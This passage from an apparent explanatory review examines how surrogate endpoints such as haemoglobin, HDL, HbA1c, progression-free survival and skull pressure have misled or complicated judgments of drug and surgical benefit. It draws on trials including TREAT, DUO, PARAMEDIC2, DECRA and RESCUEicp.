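The monitoring boards stopped the first two trials early. In CHOIR, the difference in deaths alone could have been due to chance, but the main outcome, which combined death, heart attack, stroke and hospital admission for heart failure, was 34% more frequent with the higher target. In TREAT, the largest of the three, there was no clear difference in deaths, but 101 patients on darbepoetin had a stroke, compared with 53 on placebo. That is about one extra stroke for every 42 patients given darbepoetin.

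In the Normal Hematocrit Trial, more people died in the group assigned to the higher haematocrit target, but within each group, patients with higher haematocrits were less likely to die. Healthier patients probably responded better to the drug. A doctor who saw only that patients with high haematocrits did well could easily have concluded that everyone's haematocrit should be raised.

Supporters of higher targets also expected patients to feel better, and for some people that might have justified a small added risk. The published report of the Normal Hematocrit Trial stated that physical function scores rose with haematocrit, but this again compared patients by the level they reached rather than the target they were randomly assigned. In 2012 the kidney specialist Daniel Coyne examined the fuller report that the manufacturer had sent to the FDA and found no gain in quality of life from assignment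 to the higher target. In CHOIR, quality of life improved about equally in both groups. TREAT found a small benefit. On a 52-point scale, fatigue scores improved by 4.2 points with darbepoetin and 2.8 with placebo. A more substantial benefit was that fewer patients needed a transfusion, 297 on darbepoetin compared with 496 on placebo.

Medicare pays for most dialysis in the United States, and for two decades its rules favoured larger doses of epoetin. From 1991 it paid clinics for the drug by the unit, so clinics that bought it at a discount earned more by giving more. By the mid-2000s Medicare was spending about $2 billion a year on epoetin. From 2001 it also published the share of each clinic's patients with a haematocrit of at least 33%, roughly a haemoglobin of 11 g/dl. The measure had no upper limit, so a clinic could raise its score by giving every patient more epoetin. Average haemoglobin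 among American dialysis patients rose through these years. Guidelines and a sincere belief in the drug's benefits also contributed, and it is hard to say how much of the rise was due to money.

In 2011 Medicare began to pay a fixed amount per dialysis session that included epoetin, which turned the drug from a source of income into a cost. This created a risk of under-treatment, so Medicare's first payment penalties covered patients with haemoglobin below 10 g/dl as well as those above 12. But in June 2011 the FDA dropped its recommended haemoglobin range and told doctors to use the lowest dose that would reduce the need for transfusions. Medicare then removed the penalty for low values and later added a measure of transfusions. Doses and haemoglobin levels fell, and transfusions rose somewhat. The FDA still warns on the labels of these drugs that deaths, heart attacks and strokes increase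 when doctors aim for haemoglobin above 11 g/dl.

### Torcetrapib and "good" cholesterol

People with more high-density lipoprotein (HDL) cholesterol, often called good cholesterol, have fewer heart attacks. Krumholz and Lee report that Pfizer's drug torcetrapib raised HDL by 72% and lowered low-density lipoprotein (LDL), the harmful kind, by 25%. But in December 2006 Pfizer stopped a trial of about 15,000 people because 93 patients had died on torcetrapib plus a statin, compared with 59 on the statin alone.

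Torcetrapib also raised systolic blood pressure by about 5 millimetres of mercury and increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt and lose potassium. These effects are unrelated to cholesterol and are the leading explanation for the cardiovascular harm. They do not easily account for all the extra deaths, some of which were from cancer and infections. In 2017 investigators reported that anacetrapib, a related drug without these effects, reduced major coronary events by 9%. Anacetrapib doubled HDL, but the modest benefit was about what would be expected from its effect on harmful cholesterol. Torcetrapib's toxicity was therefore probably specific to that drug, and raising HDL probably had little benefit.

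### Rosiglitazone and the trials that followed

The FDA approved the diabetes drug rosiglitazone in 1999 because it lowered blood sugar. In 2007 a pooled analysis of its trials found 43% higher odds of a heart attack (confidence interval 3% to 98%). A later trial of 4,447 patients found more heart failure but no overall rise in cardiovascular deaths and hospital admissions, as Ciani and colleagues note. European regulators suspended the drug in 2010. The FDA restricted it that year, then lifted most of the restrictions in 2013 after a new review of the trial. The drug's risk of heart failure is well established, but whether it also raises the risk of heart attack remains uncertain.

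The dispute changed how companies tested diabetes drugs. All 26 trials that led to FDA approval of a diabetes drug between 2003 and 2012 used HbA1c as the main measure of benefit, according to *Is HbA1c a valid surrogate for mortality in type 2 diabetes?* (Baechle, Scherler and colleagues, 2022). In December 2008 the FDA asked companies to show that new drugs did not cause unacceptable cardiovascular harm. Before approval, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio had to be below 1.8. If it was above 1.3, the company had to run another trial after approval.

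The FDA wanted these trials to rule out harm, but some of them found large benefits. A trial published in 2015 tested empagliflozin, which makes the kidneys pass more sugar and salt into the urine, in 7,020 patients with cardiovascular disease. Over about three years, 5.7% of patients on the drug died, compared with 8.3% on placebo. A year later, a trial of liraglutide, which imitates a gut hormone, found 15% fewer deaths. Saxagliptin also lowered blood sugar, but 3.5% of patients taking it were hospitalised for heart failure, compared with 2.8% on placebo. A doctor could not have known which of these drugs to choose by looking at the change in HbA1c.

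Lower blood sugar probably explains little of empagliflozin's benefit. The difference in HbA1c was modest, and the benefit appeared within months. Closely related drugs also help people who have heart failure but not diabetes.

Baechle and colleagues examined 205 diabetes trials and found that a drug's effect on HbA1c did not predict its effect on deaths. This is weaker evidence than the number of trials suggests, because half the comparisons lasted 26 weeks or less and the trials recorded only 361 deaths in total. The analysis also left out the large cardiovascular trials, and another analysis of those trials found that drugs that lowered HbA1c more also prevented more cardiovascular events. Baechle and colleagues object that patients in those trials could take other drugs for blood sugar, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Experts already had doubts about how well HbA1c predicts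 cardiovascular outcomes. *The Use of Surrogate Endpoints in Regulating Medicines for Cardio-Renal Disease* (Schievink, Lambers Heerspink and colleagues, 2014) surveyed 74 regulators, researchers and company staff, who rated its accuracy at 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.6 for blood pressure.

In its 2025 standards, the American Diabetes Association still suggests an HbA1c below 7% for many adults, but accepts higher values where the harms of treatment outweigh the benefits. For people with heart or kidney disease, it recommends drugs with proven benefits for those conditions, regardless of HbA1c. This is close to what Krumholz and Lee proposed in 2008.

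The FDA still accepts HbA1c as evidence that a diabetes drug works. In 2020 it withdrew the 2008 guidance and proposed that companies instead collect at least 4,000 patient-years of safety data, including patients with heart and kidney disease. That should reveal a large and common harm at much lower cost. But the empagliflozin trial collected more than 20,000 patient-years, and a programme a fifth of that size might well have missed the reduction in deaths.

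## Cancer drugs that delayed tumour growth but not death

Cancer trials often judge a drug by progression-free survival, the time from entering a trial until the cancer grows or the patient dies, whichever comes first. Unlike blood sugar or cholesterol, this measure includes deaths, yet several drugs have lengthened progression-free survival without lengthening life. Patients who took one family of blood cancer drugs may have died sooner.

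### How the two measures come apart

For most solid tumours, doctors scan patients every few weeks or months and add up the diameters of selected tumours. They count the cancer as having progressed if the total grows by at least 20% from its smallest value, or if a new tumour appears. The patient may feel no different on the day this happens. But progression usually comes well before death, so trials that measure it instead of survival can finish sooner.

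Delaying tumour growth may not lengthen life if the drug is toxic. Progression-free survival counts tumour growth and death as one event each, so a drug that prevents many progressions can improve the measure even if it kills a smaller number of patients. Deaths after progression do not count, even if the drug contributed to them.

Treatments given after progression can also shrink the difference in survival between groups, especially in trials where patients in the comparison group can switch to the new drug (crossover). If the drug works as well later as it does earlier, both groups may live equally long. And when patients live for years after progression, a real survival gain of a few months is hard to detect.

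Patients who leave follow-up can make a drug look better than it is. Statisticians count someone who stops having scans as progression-free up to the last scan, and usually assume that person had the same prospects as the patients who stayed. If side effects cause the frailest patients to drop out, those who remain will do better than the whole group would have. Overall survival is less vulnerable to this bias because investigators can often find out whether someone has died even after the scans stop.

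In a recent lung cancer trial, pembrolizumab, an immune therapy, delayed the cancer's return but had no clear effect on survival. Investigators gave the drug or a placebo to 1,177 patients after surgery to remove their tumours. They measured disease-free survival, which counts the cancer's return instead of its growth. *Adjuvant Pembrolizumab Sustains DFS Benefit in Resected NSCLC* (Kret, 2026) reports a median of 58.7 months on pembrolizumab and 43.3 on placebo. But after more than seven years, the hazard ratio for death was 0.98 (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.18).

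Drugs that delay tumour growth often do extend life. The Cancer Letter's *Tarlatamab + durvalumab extend median OS for patients with ES-SCLC* (2026) reported a trial in a fast-growing lung cancer in which adding tarlatamab to durvalumab more than tripled progression-free survival and extended median overall survival by more than eight months.

### Four drugs for blood cancers

PI3K enzymes help cells grow and survive, and their signals are often overactive in blood cancers. Between 2014 and 2021 the FDA approved four drugs that block these enzymes (idelalisib, copanlisib, duvelisib and umbralisib) to treat chronic lymphocytic leukaemia or slow-growing lymphomas. People can live with these diseases for many years.

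The FDA granted accelerated approval for the lymphomas because tumours shrank in trials with no comparison group. Response rates in follicular lymphoma ranged from 42% among 83 patients on duvelisib to 59% among 104 on copanlisib. The FDA granted idelalisib and duvelisib regular approval for leukaemia because they delayed progression in randomised trials.

In 2016 Gilead stopped three randomised trials of its drug idelalisib because more patients were dying on it, many of them from infections. Worrying results for the other three drugs followed. FDA reviewers assembled the evidence in *Phosphatidylinositol 3-Kinase (PI3K) Inhibitors in Hematologic Malignancies* (2022), a briefing for the agency's cancer advisers. The table combines their figures with updated figures the FDA presented later that year.

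| Drug and patients | Hazard ratio for progression or death | Deaths, PI3K drug | Deaths, comparison | Hazard ratio for death (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idelalisib, untreated leukaemia | 1.10 | 12 of 157 (8%) | 4 of 154 (3%) | 3.34 (1.08 to 10.39) |
| Idelalisib with rituximab, treated lymphoma | 0.50 | 10 of 191 (5%) | 1 of 95 (1%) | 4.74 (0.60 to 37.12) |
| Idelalisib with rituximab and bendamustine, treated lymphoma | 0.74 | 27 of 320 (8%) | 9 of 155 (6%) | 1.51 (0.71 to 3.23) |
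| Copanlisib, treated lymphoma | 0.52 | 56 of 307 (18%) | 32 of 151 (21%) | 0.87 (0.57 to 1.35) |
| Duvelisib, treated leukaemia | 0.52 | 80 of 160 (50%) | 70 of 159 (44%) | 1.09 (0.79 to 1.51) |
| Umbralisib, treated and untreated leukaemia | 0.55 | Not public | Not public | 1.23 (not public) |

In the first trial, the cancer progressed in no patients on idelalisib and in 10 on placebo. But 11 patients on idelalisib died without progression, compared with 2 on placebo. Progression-free survival was therefore about the same in both groups, with 11 events on idelalisib and 12 on placebo, although three times as many people had died on idelalisib.

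Copanlisib is on the list because of early deaths, although its hazard ratio was below 1. After two years, 86% of patients given copanlisib were alive, compared with 90% of the placebo group. The survival curves crossed later.

Most of the intervals include 1, so few of these trials would prove much alone. The FDA reviewers were more concerned that the same pattern had appeared in six trials of four related drugs, and called this "unprecedented in oncology".

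### Duvelisib in detail

The duvelisib trial, called DUO, followed patients the longest. It enrolled 319 people whose leukaemia had returned or resisted treatment. Investigators randomly assigned them to two groups. One group took duvelisib until the cancer progressed or the side effects became intolerable, and the other received up to seven cycles of an older drug, ofatumumab.

Median progression-free survival was 13.3 months on duvelisib and 9.9 on ofatumumab, with a hazard ratio of 0.52 (0.39 to 0.69). The cancer progressed in 74 patients on duvelisib and 101 on ofatumumab, while 19 patients on duvelisib and 9 on ofatumumab died without progression. In September 2018 the FDA approved duvelisib for patients who had received at least two treatments, and required the company to report five years of survival data. Among those patients, survival initially looked slightly better on duvelisib,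 with a hazard ratio for death of 0.82 (0.49 to 1.37). By the final analysis the hazard ratio was 1.06 (0.71 to 1.58).

In the whole trial, median survival was 52.3 months on duvelisib and 63.3 on ofatumumab. That 11-month gap makes the difference look larger than it was. After four years, 54% of each group were alive, and after five years, 46% were alive on duvelisib and 50% on ofatumumab. When about half the patients are alive and few are dying each month, a small difference in survival can change the median by many months.

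*Duvelisib* (Richardson, 2022), an FDA presentation to its advisers, reports that side effects killed 23 of the 158 patients who took duvelisib and 5 of the 155 who took ofatumumab. Infections accounted for 14 of those deaths on duvelisib and 1 on ofatumumab. Duvelisib blocks forms of PI3K that immune cells need, so it plausibly contributed to the infection deaths. Patients also took duvelisib for longer, a median of 12 months against 5, which gave side effects more time to appear. Cancer killed 21 patients in the duvelisib group and 26 in the ofatumumab group, so any reduction in cancer deaths was smaller than the increase in deaths from side effects.

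A lower dose might have caused less harm. In an early study, tumours responded about as often at 25 mg twice a day, the dose the company chose, as at 75 mg. Only a handful of patients received less than 25 mg, though some of them responded too. Severe infections became more common as exposure to the drug rose.

### Few deaths and many switches

The drugs' makers and some clinicians replied that the survival data were too immature or too confounded to justify withdrawing them from use. Their case was reasonable, because the companies had designed most of these trials mainly to measure progression, and the three that Gilead stopped early had recorded only 16, 11 and 36 deaths. FDA reviewers acknowledged that the estimates were very uncertain.

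Two other idelalisib trials also had the opposite result, with lower death rates on the drug. Among 220 people with previously treated leukaemia who were too ill for standard chemotherapy, 17 died on idelalisib plus rituximab, compared with 40 on rituximab alone (hazard ratio 0.34, interval 0.19 to 0.60). In a larger trial of people with previously treated leukaemia, the hazard ratio was 0.67. The FDA considered both survival analyses exploratory, but it remains possible that idelalisib helps people with few alternatives and harms those with less to gain.

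Crossover makes DUO's survival result especially hard to interpret, because 90 of the 159 patients assigned to ofatumumab later took duvelisib. These switches would hide some of the benefit if duvelisib lengthens life, or some of the harm if it shortens life. Nine of the 90 died from side effects after switching. FDA statisticians used two models to estimate the result without crossover and got hazard ratios of 1.06 and 1.22. Both confidence intervals included 1, and both models depend on assumptions that nobody can check, but neither suggests that crossover concealed a survival benefit.

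TG Therapeutics, which made umbralisib, cited the pandemic as an explanation, since leaving out deaths from COVID-19 lowered the hazard ratio for death from 1.23 to 1.04. That adjustment is hard to defend for a drug that can weaken the immune system, because some of those patients might have survived the infection if they had not taken the drug.

The trials show that a large delay in progression was poor evidence of longer survival and that some patients died from the treatment, but they do not prove that every one of these drugs shortened lives.

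On 21 April 2022 the FDA's cancer advisers voted 16 to 0, with one abstention, that randomised trials should support any future approval of a PI3K inhibitor for blood cancers. Companies had already given up the lymphoma approvals for duvelisib in December 2021 and idelalisib in February 2022, and umbralisib left the market in May 2022. Bayer decided to withdraw copanlisib in 2023 after another trial failed to show that the drug delayed progression.

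Some of these withdrawals were not admissions of harm. Gilead said it could not recruit enough patients for the trial the FDA required, and duvelisib's maker decided for business reasons not to start its confirmatory lymphoma trial. Duvelisib kept its leukaemia approval at the time, but in September 2022 the advisers voted 8 to 4 that its risks outweighed its benefits for leukaemia patients.

### Bevacizumab in breast cancer

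Bevacizumab blocks the growth of the blood vessels that feed tumours. In a trial of 722 patients with advanced breast cancer, adding it to the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel doubled median progression-free survival from 5.9 to 11.8 months. Median overall survival was 26.7 months with bevacizumab and 25.2 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The FDA granted accelerated approval in February 2008 based on the improvement in progression-free survival.

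In two further trials, bevacizumab combined with other chemotherapy drugs delayed tumour growth by only about one to three months and did not clearly improve survival. In November 2011 the FDA revoked the breast cancer approval, citing side effects that included severe high blood pressure, bleeding and holes in the stomach or bowel. The drug remained approved for other cancers.

The FDA was concerned both that the drug had not lengthened survival and that later trials had not reproduced the original delay, though some accounts attribute its decision entirely to survival. European regulators considered much the same evidence and kept bevacizumab available for use with paclitaxel, the combination that had produced the longest delay. How much a patient should value a delay that does not lengthen life depends largely on their quality of life during those months.

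### Whether a delay makes life better

Keeping a tumour small might spare a patient pain or breathlessness, or postpone harsher chemotherapy. Kovic and colleagues (2018) looked for such a benefit in 38 randomised trials with 13,979 patients and 12 types of cancer. They found no significant association between a treatment's effect on progression-free survival and its effect on patient-reported quality of life. For each extra month of median progression-free survival, the estimated gain in overall quality of life was 0.12 points (interval −0.27 to 0.52).

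Some patients may still benefit. An average across 12 cancers could hide a benefit in one where growing tumours cause severe symptoms. Many trials also stop giving patients questionnaires once the cancer progresses, so they miss the decline that a drug may have postponed. But a company that wants to claim that delaying tumour growth improves patients' lives should measure whether it does. The makers of the PI3K inhibitors collected little such data, and in DUO a fatigue questionnaire showed no benefit from duvelisib.

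Newer reviews have counted how often a treatment improves both length and quality of life. Samuel and colleagues (2022) reviewed 45 phase 3 trials, the large trials that usually precede approval. Eleven reported better quality of life, and seven of those also reported longer survival. Delayed progression was about as common in those 11 trials (6 of 11) as in the rest (17 of 34). Sherry and colleagues (2025) reviewed 791 phase 3 trials and found longer survival in 28%, better quality of life in 11% and both in 6%. The last two figures may be low partly because many trials never measured or published quality of life.

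### Survival as a planned safety check

In August 2025 the FDA responded to cases like these with draft guidance for drug companies, *Approaches to Assessment of Overall Survival in Oncology Clinical Trials*. It recommends overall survival as the main endpoint where that is feasible, for example in metastatic pancreatic cancer, which usually kills quickly. Where it is not feasible, the FDA still wants companies to plan in advance how they will check in each randomised cancer trial whether the drug shortens life.

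The plan resembles the FDA's 2008 rule for diabetes drugs, except that the company chooses and justifies the hazard ratio for death that its trial should be able to rule out. In large trials, investigators should analyse survival early enough to limit patients' exposure to a harmful drug. They should keep following people who stop treatment and count deaths from every cause, including COVID-19, in the main analysis. If a drug delays progression but its effect on survival is still very uncertain, the FDA suggests accelerated approval, with regular approval to follow once the survival data are clearer.

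Many trials record too few deaths to rule out harm. With two equal groups and D deaths in total, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is roughly the estimated hazard ratio multiplied by e^(3.92/√D). DUO recorded 150 deaths, which gives a multiplier of about 1.38 and an upper limit of 1.50, close to the reported 1.51. To rule out a hazard ratio of 1.3, a company whose drug had no effect on survival would need about 224 deaths for an even chance of success and about 456 for an 80% chance. The idelalisib trial in untreated leukaemia had recorded 16 deaths. The FDA therefore allows looser tests, such as a 90% interval, when deaths are few.

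The guidance was still a draft in July 2026, according to FDA's *Oncology Center of Excellence Guidance Documents*. Even a final version would not bind companies, as BioSpace's *FDA Looks To Raise Survival Bar for Cancer Drug Approvals* points out. Analysts quoted in the article noted that the draft does not address accelerated approvals based on trials with no comparison group, which is how all four PI3K inhibitors first reached lymphoma patients.

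### Is ruling out harm enough?

Bishal Gyawali, a cancer researcher at Queen's University in Canada, welcomed the emphasis on survival but objected to treating it as a safety measure. In a post reproduced in OncoDaily's *Draft Guidance on Overall Survival Assessment in Oncology Trials*, he wrote that a safety endpoint tests only whether survival is worse, while an efficacy endpoint tests whether it is better. A drug with a hazard ratio of 1.00 and an interval from 0.80 to 1.25 would pass a safety test with a threshold of 1.3. Its patients would still face side effects and costs with no evidence of longer life, so the case for the drug would depend on whether it improved their quality of life.

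The industry group PhRMA warned that analysing survival repeatedly while few patients have died makes a false sign of harm more likely, according to Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders ask for flexibility, more examples in FDA guidance on overall survival*. The charity Friends of Cancer Research asked the FDA to consider serious side effects, stopped treatment and quality of life alongside deaths, because these can reveal harm sooner. Considering them would have helped with the PI3K inhibitors, since severe infections were common well before the survival results were mature. But this approach works best alongside counting deaths, because side effects alone cannot show whether a drug's benefits outweigh them.

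The FDA wants companies to limit crossover mainly to diseases with few other treatments, because it blurs the comparison of survival. But Gyawali and two colleagues argue that many trials should require it, according to OncoDaily's *The New FDA Guidance on Overall Survival Assessment in Cancer Drug Trials*. When a drug already helps patients with advanced disease, a trial of earlier use should let the comparison group have it later. Otherwise the trial compares early treatment with no treatment, which is not the choice patients face. In its comments to the FDA, Novartis similarly distinguished crossover to an approved drug from crossover to an experimental one. This distinction seems right, and DUO shows the danger of switching patients to a drug whose effect on survival is still unknown.

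Other researchers think the bigger problem is a shortage of good surrogate endpoints. *Proxy Praxis* (2025), from the US think tank Institute for Progress, argues that the shorter trials these endpoints allow bring useful drugs to patients sooner and encourage companies to develop more of them. It cites a 2015 study which estimated that getting a drug to market one year sooner raises research investment by 7 to 23%. In the same study, blood cancers, where 92% of approvals relied on surrogate endpoints, attracted more than twice as much private investment as solid tumours, where 53% did. Other differences between these diseases may explain part of that gap, and the field that attracted more investment also produced the PI3K inhibitors. Still, patients who might benefit from a good drug can die while a survival trial runs.

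The think tank acknowledges that progression-free survival predicts overall survival well in advanced colorectal cancer but poorly in breast cancer. It also complains that the FDA seldom re-examines measures it has accepted for years while holding new ones to a high standard. In 2013, researchers began work to qualify bone density as a surrogate endpoint for osteoporosis trials. Decades of trial data already existed, but the FDA did not agree until December 2025. Any company can use a measure once the FDA has qualified it, so no single company has much reason to pay for the work.

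Gyawali's group also wants the FDA to publish how strongly each surrogate endpoint predicts survival, so the two sides largely agree here. Better testing would make it safer to approve drugs based on progression-free survival in cancers where it has a good record. Researchers would still need to count deaths, because that record comes from older drugs and a new drug may be toxic in ways the older ones were not.

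## Treatments that save lives but leave severe brain damage

Counting deaths in a trial can reveal that a drug shrinks tumours but kills patients. Death counts are less informative in emergencies that cut off the brain's blood supply, because a treatment can save someone's life too late to save their brain. Adrenaline for cardiac arrest and surgery for severe brain swelling have both increased survival in large trials, but many of the extra survivors were severely disabled. The apparent size of the benefit depends on which survivors the investigators count as successes.

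### Adrenaline for cardiac arrest

When the heart stops pumping, a person loses consciousness within seconds and dies unless somebody acts quickly. Paramedics start with chest compressions, rescue breaths and, for some heart rhythms, electric shocks. If these fail, they inject adrenaline (epinephrine). The drug narrows the arteries, which pushes more blood into the heart muscle and makes the heart more likely to restart. It may also reduce blood flow through the brain's smallest vessels, according to *Improving vasopressor use in cardiac arrest*.

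Doctors had used adrenaline this way for half a century with little evidence from randomised trials. Observational studies suggested that it restarted more hearts but did not improve long-term recovery, and might worsen it. But paramedics tend to give more adrenaline to people whose hearts are harder to restart, so these studies could not show whether the drug itself affected recovery. An Australian trial that compared the drug with a placebo closed after enrolling 601 of a planned 5,000 patients.

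The much larger PARAMEDIC2 trial ran from December 2014 to October 2017 in five ambulance services in England and Wales. Paramedics gave 8,014 adults either adrenaline or salt water from identical syringes. Unconscious patients could not consent, so the investigators publicised the trial, offered bracelets to people who wanted to opt out, and sought consent from survivors or their representatives afterwards.

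*A Randomized Trial of Epinephrine in Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2018) found that 3.2% of patients given adrenaline were alive after 30 days, compared with 2.4% of those given a placebo. The investigators also scored disability on the modified Rankin scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (dead), and counted a score of 3 or less as a good neurological outcome. At 3, a patient has moderate disability and needs some help, but can walk unaided. At 4, they cannot walk or attend to their bodily needs without help, and at 5 they need constant care. In the adrenaline group, 2.2% of patients left hospital with a good outcome, compared with 1.9% in the placebo group.

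The table restates the results per 1,000 patients, using counts from the full trial report, *Adrenaline to improve survival in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Perkins, Ji and colleagues, 2021).

| Outcome per 1,000 patients | Adrenaline | Placebo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart restarted before reaching hospital | 363 | 117 | 246 |
| Alive on admission to hospital | 238 | 80 | 158 |
| Alive after 30 days | 32.4 | 23.5 | 8.9 |
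| Left hospital with a good outcome (score 0 to 3) | 21.7 | 18.5 | 3.2 |
| Left hospital severely impaired (score 4 or 5) | 9.7 | 4.0 | 5.7 |

Adrenaline tripled the number of patients whose hearts restarted, but most of them died in hospital. About nine more people per 1,000 left hospital alive, three with a good outcome and six with severe impairment.

The figure of three is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 fewer good outcomes per 1,000 to 9 more, so the trial neither established a benefit nor ruled one out. If the true difference is 3.2 per 1,000, a trial would need roughly 60,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting it. Recruiting them at PARAMEDIC2's rate would take more than twenty years.

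Among survivors with a known score, 39 of 126 (31%) in the adrenaline group were severely impaired when they left hospital, compared with 16 of 90 (18%) in the placebo group. Adrenaline may damage the brain, but the difference could also arise because it kept alive some people who would otherwise have died, and who had probably gone without oxygen for longest. So although patients were randomly assigned to adrenaline or placebo, the two groups of survivors are not alike. Counting impaired survivors as a share of everyone treated, as in the table, avoids this problem.

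The result also depends on which scores the investigators counted as a good outcome. If they had required a score of 2 or less (slight disability at most), 52 patients given adrenaline and 54 given the placebo would have met the threshold on leaving hospital. At six months, 57 adrenaline patients and 41 placebo patients would have met it, but scores were missing for 16 of the 117 surviving adrenaline patients and 18 of the 85 surviving placebo patients.

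### A year after the cardiac arrest

Most of the survival benefit lasted. *Long term outcomes of participants in the PARAMEDIC2 randomised trial of adrenaline* (Haywood, Ji and colleagues, 2021) reports that 107 patients given adrenaline (2.7%) were alive after twelve months, compared with 80 given the placebo (2.0%).

At six months, 46% of the adrenaline survivors who answered a questionnaire needed someone's help with everyday activities, compared with 33% of the placebo survivors. Only 44% of adrenaline survivors reported a complete mental recovery, compared with 52% on placebo. But more patients survived with adrenaline, so about 9 per 1,000 of all patients given it reported a complete mental recovery, compared with 6 per 1,000 in the placebo group.

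Haywood and colleagues note that the modified Rankin scale, a measure of disability, is insensitive to memory loss and post-traumatic stress. Answers from people who knew the survivors suggested that 47% had significant cognitive impairment at six months, with little difference between the groups. The true figure may be higher, because many survivors did not return questionnaires and those with severe disabilities had been less likely to take part in the three-month follow-up.

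Before the trial, the investigators consulted patient representatives about which outcomes to measure. They also presented their plans to 280 members of the public with an interest in first aid, 243 of whom gave their views. In their detailed account, Perkins and colleagues state that long-term survival was important to 95% and short-term survival was not. In the report's plain-English summary, however, they write that 95% valued long-term survival with good brain function above just being alive. These preferences differ, because someone who does not care about surviving for a few extra hours may still want to live for years with a severe disability. The detailed account is probably closer to what people were asked, and it does not show how they would have weighed the three good outcomes against the six severely impaired survivors. Perkins and colleagues call for more research on that question.

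Adrenaline also cost the National Health Service an estimated £81,070 for each quality-adjusted life year gained (a year of life weighted for its quality), well above the £20,000 to £30,000 it usually accepts. The International Liaison Committee on Resuscitation, which had called for a placebo-controlled trial, still recommended adrenaline in 2019.

### Removing part of the skull

After a severe head injury, the brain can swell. Because the skull cannot expand, the pressure inside it rises and can cut off the brain's blood supply. Doctors monitor this pressure as a biomarker and try to lower it with sedation, drugs and fluid drainage. If it stays high, surgeons can perform a decompressive craniectomy, in which they remove a large piece of skull and open the membrane beneath to give the brain room to swell. They usually repair the skull weeks or months later.

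The DECRA trial, run mainly in Australia and New Zealand, tested the operation as an early treatment. It enrolled 155 adults under 60 with widespread brain injury, whose skull pressure had exceeded 20 millimetres of mercury for more than 15 minutes within an hour despite initial treatment. Surgery lowered the pressure and shortened patients' time on a ventilator. But Cooper, Rosenfeld and colleagues report in *Patient Outcomes at Twelve Months after Early Decompressive Craniectomy* that six months later, 70% of the surgical group were dead, vegetative or severely disabled, compared with 51% of those on standard care. Death rates were almost equal, at 19% and 18%, so nearly all of the difference was in the survivors' condition.

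By twelve months some patients had improved, and the gap had narrowed to 59% against 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. Eight surgical patients were in a vegetative state, compared with two on standard care. Six surgical patients had made a good recovery, compared with 17 on standard care. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the operation may injure the brain by letting it bulge through the opening, which stretches nerve fibres and presses the frontal lobes against the edge of the bone.

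Critics questioned whether DECRA had tested the operation on the right patients. *Decompressive craniectomy*, a primer for acute care staff, points out that the investigators enrolled fewer than 5% of the people they screened, and that some of those who had surgery probably did not need it. The surgical group may also have started with worse injuries. On arrival at hospital, 73% had at least one pupil that reacted to light, compared with 88% of the standard-care group. Cooper and colleagues reply that the groups were similar by the time patients were randomly assigned, and that the harm at six months remained after they adjusted for severity. Their defence is reasonable, but they had used the pupil readings from arrival in their earlier analysis and changed the method after seeing the results.

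A second trial, RESCUEicp, tested the operation as a last resort. It enrolled 408 patients aged 10 to 65 whose skull pressure had stayed above 25 millimetres of mercury for at least an hour despite two stages of treatment. Half were assigned to surgery and half to continued medical treatment, which could include barbiturates, drugs that lower pressure by suppressing brain activity. The median time with pressure above 25 was 5 hours after surgery and 17 hours with medical treatment. This time the surgical group also had fewer deaths, with 26.9% dead after six months compared with 48.9% of the medical group.

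Surgery therefore lowered skull pressure in both trials but reduced deaths in only one. A likely reason is that RESCUEicp's patients were in much greater danger. Fewer than one in five DECRA patients died on standard care, so surgery could save fewer lives and its harms mattered more. The type of injury probably does not explain the difference, because most RESCUEicp patients also had widespread injuries, as *Guidelines for the Management of Severe Traumatic Brain Injury* (2020) notes.

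In RESCUEicp, 37% of the medical group eventually had the operation too, which probably shrank the measured difference between the groups. Better evidence may not come soon, because the trial took more than ten years and 52 hospitals, and *Deciding Under Uncertainty* describes a repeat as unlikely.

### Where to draw the line

RESCUEicp measured recovery on the Extended Glasgow Outcome Scale, which has eight categories from death to full recovery. The table shows patients' outcomes after twelve months, with the two grades of moderate disability combined and the two grades of good recovery combined.

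| Condition after twelve months | Surgery (194 patients) | Medical treatment (179 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Dead | 30.4% | 52.0% |
| Vegetative state | 6.2% | 1.7% |
| Lower severe disability (depends on others for care) | 18.0% | 14.0% |
| Upper severe disability (independent at home but not outside) | 13.4% | 3.9% |
| Moderate disability (independent at home and outside) | 22.2% | 20.1% |
| Good recovery | 9.8% | 8.4% |

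To get a single success rate, the investigators had to choose a category and count everyone in that category or a better one as a success. The next table shows the rates each choice would have given. The advantage is the difference between the two rounded percentages.

| Lowest condition that counts as success | Surgery | Medical treatment | Advantage of surgery | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
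| Alive in any condition | 69.6% | 48.0% | 21.6 points | 11.8 to 31.3 |
| Lower severe disability | 63.4% | 46.4% | 17.0 points | 7.1 to 27.0 |
| Upper severe disability | 45.4% | 32.4% | 13.0 points | 3.2 to 22.8 |
| Moderate disability | 32.0% | 28.5% | 3.5 points | −5.8 to 12.8 |
| Good recovery | 9.8% | 8.4% | 1.4 points | −4.4 to 7.2 |

Data from the same patients can therefore support a claim that surgery has a large benefit or that it has no clear benefit.

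Most brain injury trials count moderate disability or better as a favourable outcome and group anything worse with death. RESCUEicp also counted upper severe disability as favourable, because its investigators expected many poor outcomes in patients this badly injured and some trials of skull surgery after a stroke had set a similarly low threshold. People with upper severe disability can look after themselves at home for much of the day but need help with shopping or travel.

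Cooper and colleagues, who ran DECRA, call this a valid approach but object to the label "favourable". They point out that for decades a favourable outcome in these trials had meant independence both inside and outside the home, and surgery in RESCUEicp did not increase the number of people who achieved that. In their view, it is a matter of opinion for patients and families whether being able to stay at home alone but not go to the shops is a good result. The RESCUEicp investigators chose their threshold before seeing the results, so they could not have picked it to make the results look better, but patients might have chosen a different one.

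The results also depended on when patients were assessed. At six months, 42.8% of the surgical group and 34.6% of the medical group had a favourable outcome by the investigators' definition, a difference that could be due to chance. By twelve months the difference had grown to 13 percentage points and was unlikely to be due to chance. Kolias, Adams and colleagues (2022) followed the patients for two years and found that 30% of the surgical group had improved by at least one category since the six-month assessment, compared with 14% of the medical group.

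| Per 100 patients treated with surgery | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra survivors | 22 | 22 | 21 |
| Of whom vegetative | 6 | 5 | 4 |
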